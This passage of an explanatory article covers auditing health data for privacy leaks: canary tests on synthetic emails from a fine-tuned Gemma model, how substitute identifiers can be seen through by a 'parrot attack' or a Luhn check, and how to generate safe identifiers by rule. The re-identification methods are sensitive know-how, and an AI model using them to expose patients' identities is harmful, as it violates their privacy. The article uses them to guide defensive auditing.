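In June 2026, Google researchers described a more sensitive test in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails with canaries added, and had it write 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a fresh copy of the original Gemma on the synthetic emails, so that faint traces of a canary across many emails could add up in one model. Each canary's score was the difference between its log-probability under this newly trained copy and under the original Gemma, the reference model.

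The table shows the share of planted canaries that each test identified at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Each canary appeared ten times in the training data.

| Type of canary | Word-pair test | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Real Enron emails | 1.4 percent | 12.3 percent |
| Ordinary opening with an unlikely ending | 1.8 percent | 17.2 percent |
| Emails written by a model at temperature 2 | 1.5 percent | 32.7 percent |
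| Random tokens | 1.3 percent | 2.4 percent |

The word-pair test was barely better than guessing, though it might have done better with the reference models that Meeus and colleagues used, which neither test had here. The second model could also complete some canaries when given their first 50 tokens, even though it had trained only on synthetic emails. Someone who downloads a synthetic dataset could train a model on it and do the same.

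With three copies of each canary, the second model identified 1.8 to 2.8 percent at the same threshold. The number of copies of most patients' records is probably closer to three than to ten. Random tokens were hard to detect even with ten copies, which suggests that random identity numbers may be hard to detect too. However, nine digits in a normal email are much less unusual than 60 random tokens in a row. The researchers also made canaries with invented names, addresses and phone numbers, but their results for synthetic text do not include them.

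The test in the row for real emails is particularly useful for auditors who don't have the generator, because it doesn't require made-up canaries. A hospital could set aside some of its real notes before generating synthetic ones from the rest, train a second model on the synthetic notes, and compare that model's scores for the real notes it used and the ones it set aside. To focus on identifiers, it could score only the digits of each patient's number. In the Google experiments, training each second model took about four hours on 32 specialized chips, so this test takes far more computation than counting word pairs.

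### Real identifiers hidden among substitutes

Hospitals also share real notes after software has replaced the identifiers in them with realistic substitutes. The software may miss a few identifiers, so the auditor has to look for real ones among many invented ones.

*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* explains that developers usually test de-identification software on notes in which people have marked the identifiers by hand. Software that finds nearly all of them can still leave many patients exposed. If a note contains 20 identifiers and the software has a 98 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, 33 percent of such notes will still contain at least one real identifier.

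De-identification software can replace the identifiers it finds in a note with realistic substitutes, a method known as *hiding in plain sight*. A reader then can't easily tell which names the software missed. If the software used a label such as "[NAME]" instead, any name still in the note would obviously be real. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes the method's use on clinical notes at Stanford, and *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data* (Farrow, Wilde and colleagues, 2022) examines the risk of misidentification when Scottish health services use it.

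In one test of this protection, four people tried to pick out the remaining real identifiers in notes from two health care organizations. They found 27 percent on average, and only 37 percent of the identifiers they flagged were real. Readers from the organization that had produced the notes found 32 percent, compared with 22 percent for outsiders. The share found ranged from 9 percent for ages to 45 percent for organization names.

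A machine-assisted method called the *parrot attack* does considerably better. The attacker marks everything that looks like an identifier in half of the published notes and trains a program to find similar ones in the other half. Because the hospital's software had already replaced most of the real identifiers, the attacker's program learns mainly from the kinds that the hospital's software can find. An identifier that the attacker's program misses is more likely to be real, because the hospital's software may well have missed it too.

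Researchers tried this on 800 outpatient notes from a health care system in Washington State. The notes still contained 310 real identifiers, and the simulated attacker correctly flagged 211 of them, or 68 percent. It also flagged 191 substitutes, so only slightly more than half of what it flagged was real. Substitutes give some protection, but a hospital should not rely on them to hide a third of the real identifiers it fails to remove.

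*A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* identifies another weakness in existing systems, which usually give a patient the same substitute name throughout so that the notes stay readable. If "Ana Ruiz" becomes "Mary Jones" 11 times and the software misses the twelfth mention, the name that differs is probably the real one. The paper proposes a different way of choosing substitutes to reduce this risk. Substitutes can also fit their context badly. When Stanford described its system, it matched substitute names to a patient's gender but not to their ethnicity, so a name that clashes with the rest of a note might be recognizable as a substitute.

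These tests mainly covered names, dates, ages and organizations. Formatted numbers have an additional problem, because a format check may separate the real ones from the substitutes. Suppose a set of notes contains 20 real card numbers that the software missed and 1,000 substitutes made of random digits. Only about 100 of the substitutes will pass the Luhn check. An attacker who keeps only the numbers that pass cuts the list from 1,020 to about 120 and raises the share of real numbers from 2 to 17 percent. Substitutes should therefore have correct check digits whenever the real numbers do.

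### Generating identifiers by rule

For fully synthetic data, the simplest solution is to remove the identifier columns from the hospital's records before the generator receives them, so that it can't leak the identity numbers in those columns. A separate program can then fill in the columns by rule, without using the real numbers.

The program should preferably use numbers that the issuer will never give to anyone. For US Social Security numbers, the prefix 666 alone provides 989,901 combinations after applying the other format rules. In North America, the fictional phone number range from 555-0100 to 555-0199 has only 100 numbers per area code, so a dataset with 100,000 people in one city would have to use each about 1,000 times. Twelve-digit numbers starting with 0 or 1 are not valid Aadhaar numbers for people, but they may not stay safe to use because the designers had later uses in mind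 for them. There are so many possible version-4 UUIDs that they don't need a reserved range.

Random numbers in a valid format are less safe. The Google researchers generated their invented contact details with Faker, a library for making up test data. The phone number in their published example is not from the fictional range, so it could belong to someone. About 62 percent of random valid Social Security numbers will have been issued, and using them could cause trouble for their owners. Developers may still want valid numbers, because the software they are testing might reject anything that starts with 666.

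The rule must also not depend on the real number. Adding a constant to every number or replacing each number with a hash would let someone work backward to the originals. If the synthetic data has several tables, the program should assign one new number to each synthetic patient and use it in every table, so that the patient's records can still be linked.

Reserved ranges also make the audit easier. If every Social Security number in the data is supposed to start with 666, the auditor can search all the columns and any free text for numbers that do not. Any such number came from the generator, which may have reproduced it from its earlier training, copied it from a note that nobody had cleaned, or invented it. In real notes whose identifiers have been replaced with substitutes, however, reserved ranges would defeat hiding in plain sight. Only the real numbers that the software had missed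 would have normal prefixes, so an attacker could find them with the same search.

Replacing the identifiers leaves the other columns unprotected. The only person from "Holland-Netherlands" would be just as exposed with a made-up identity number, and a rare diagnosis or an unusual combination of age and postcode can also expose someone. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record, protects these columns as well. In tests by Ward and colleagues, edit distance found almost nothing in the data from a generator with this protection (AUCs of 0.48 to 0.53). But prediction models trained on that data did no better than guessing on real records, with an average AUC of 0.50, compared with 0.92 for models trained on RealTabFormer's data.

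The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, which Ponomareva and colleagues call the *privacy unit* and consider essential to understanding what differential privacy protects. If a hospital protects each visit with ε = 1 and a patient has visited 40 times, the guarantee for that patient may be as weak as ε = 40, which is practically no guarantee.
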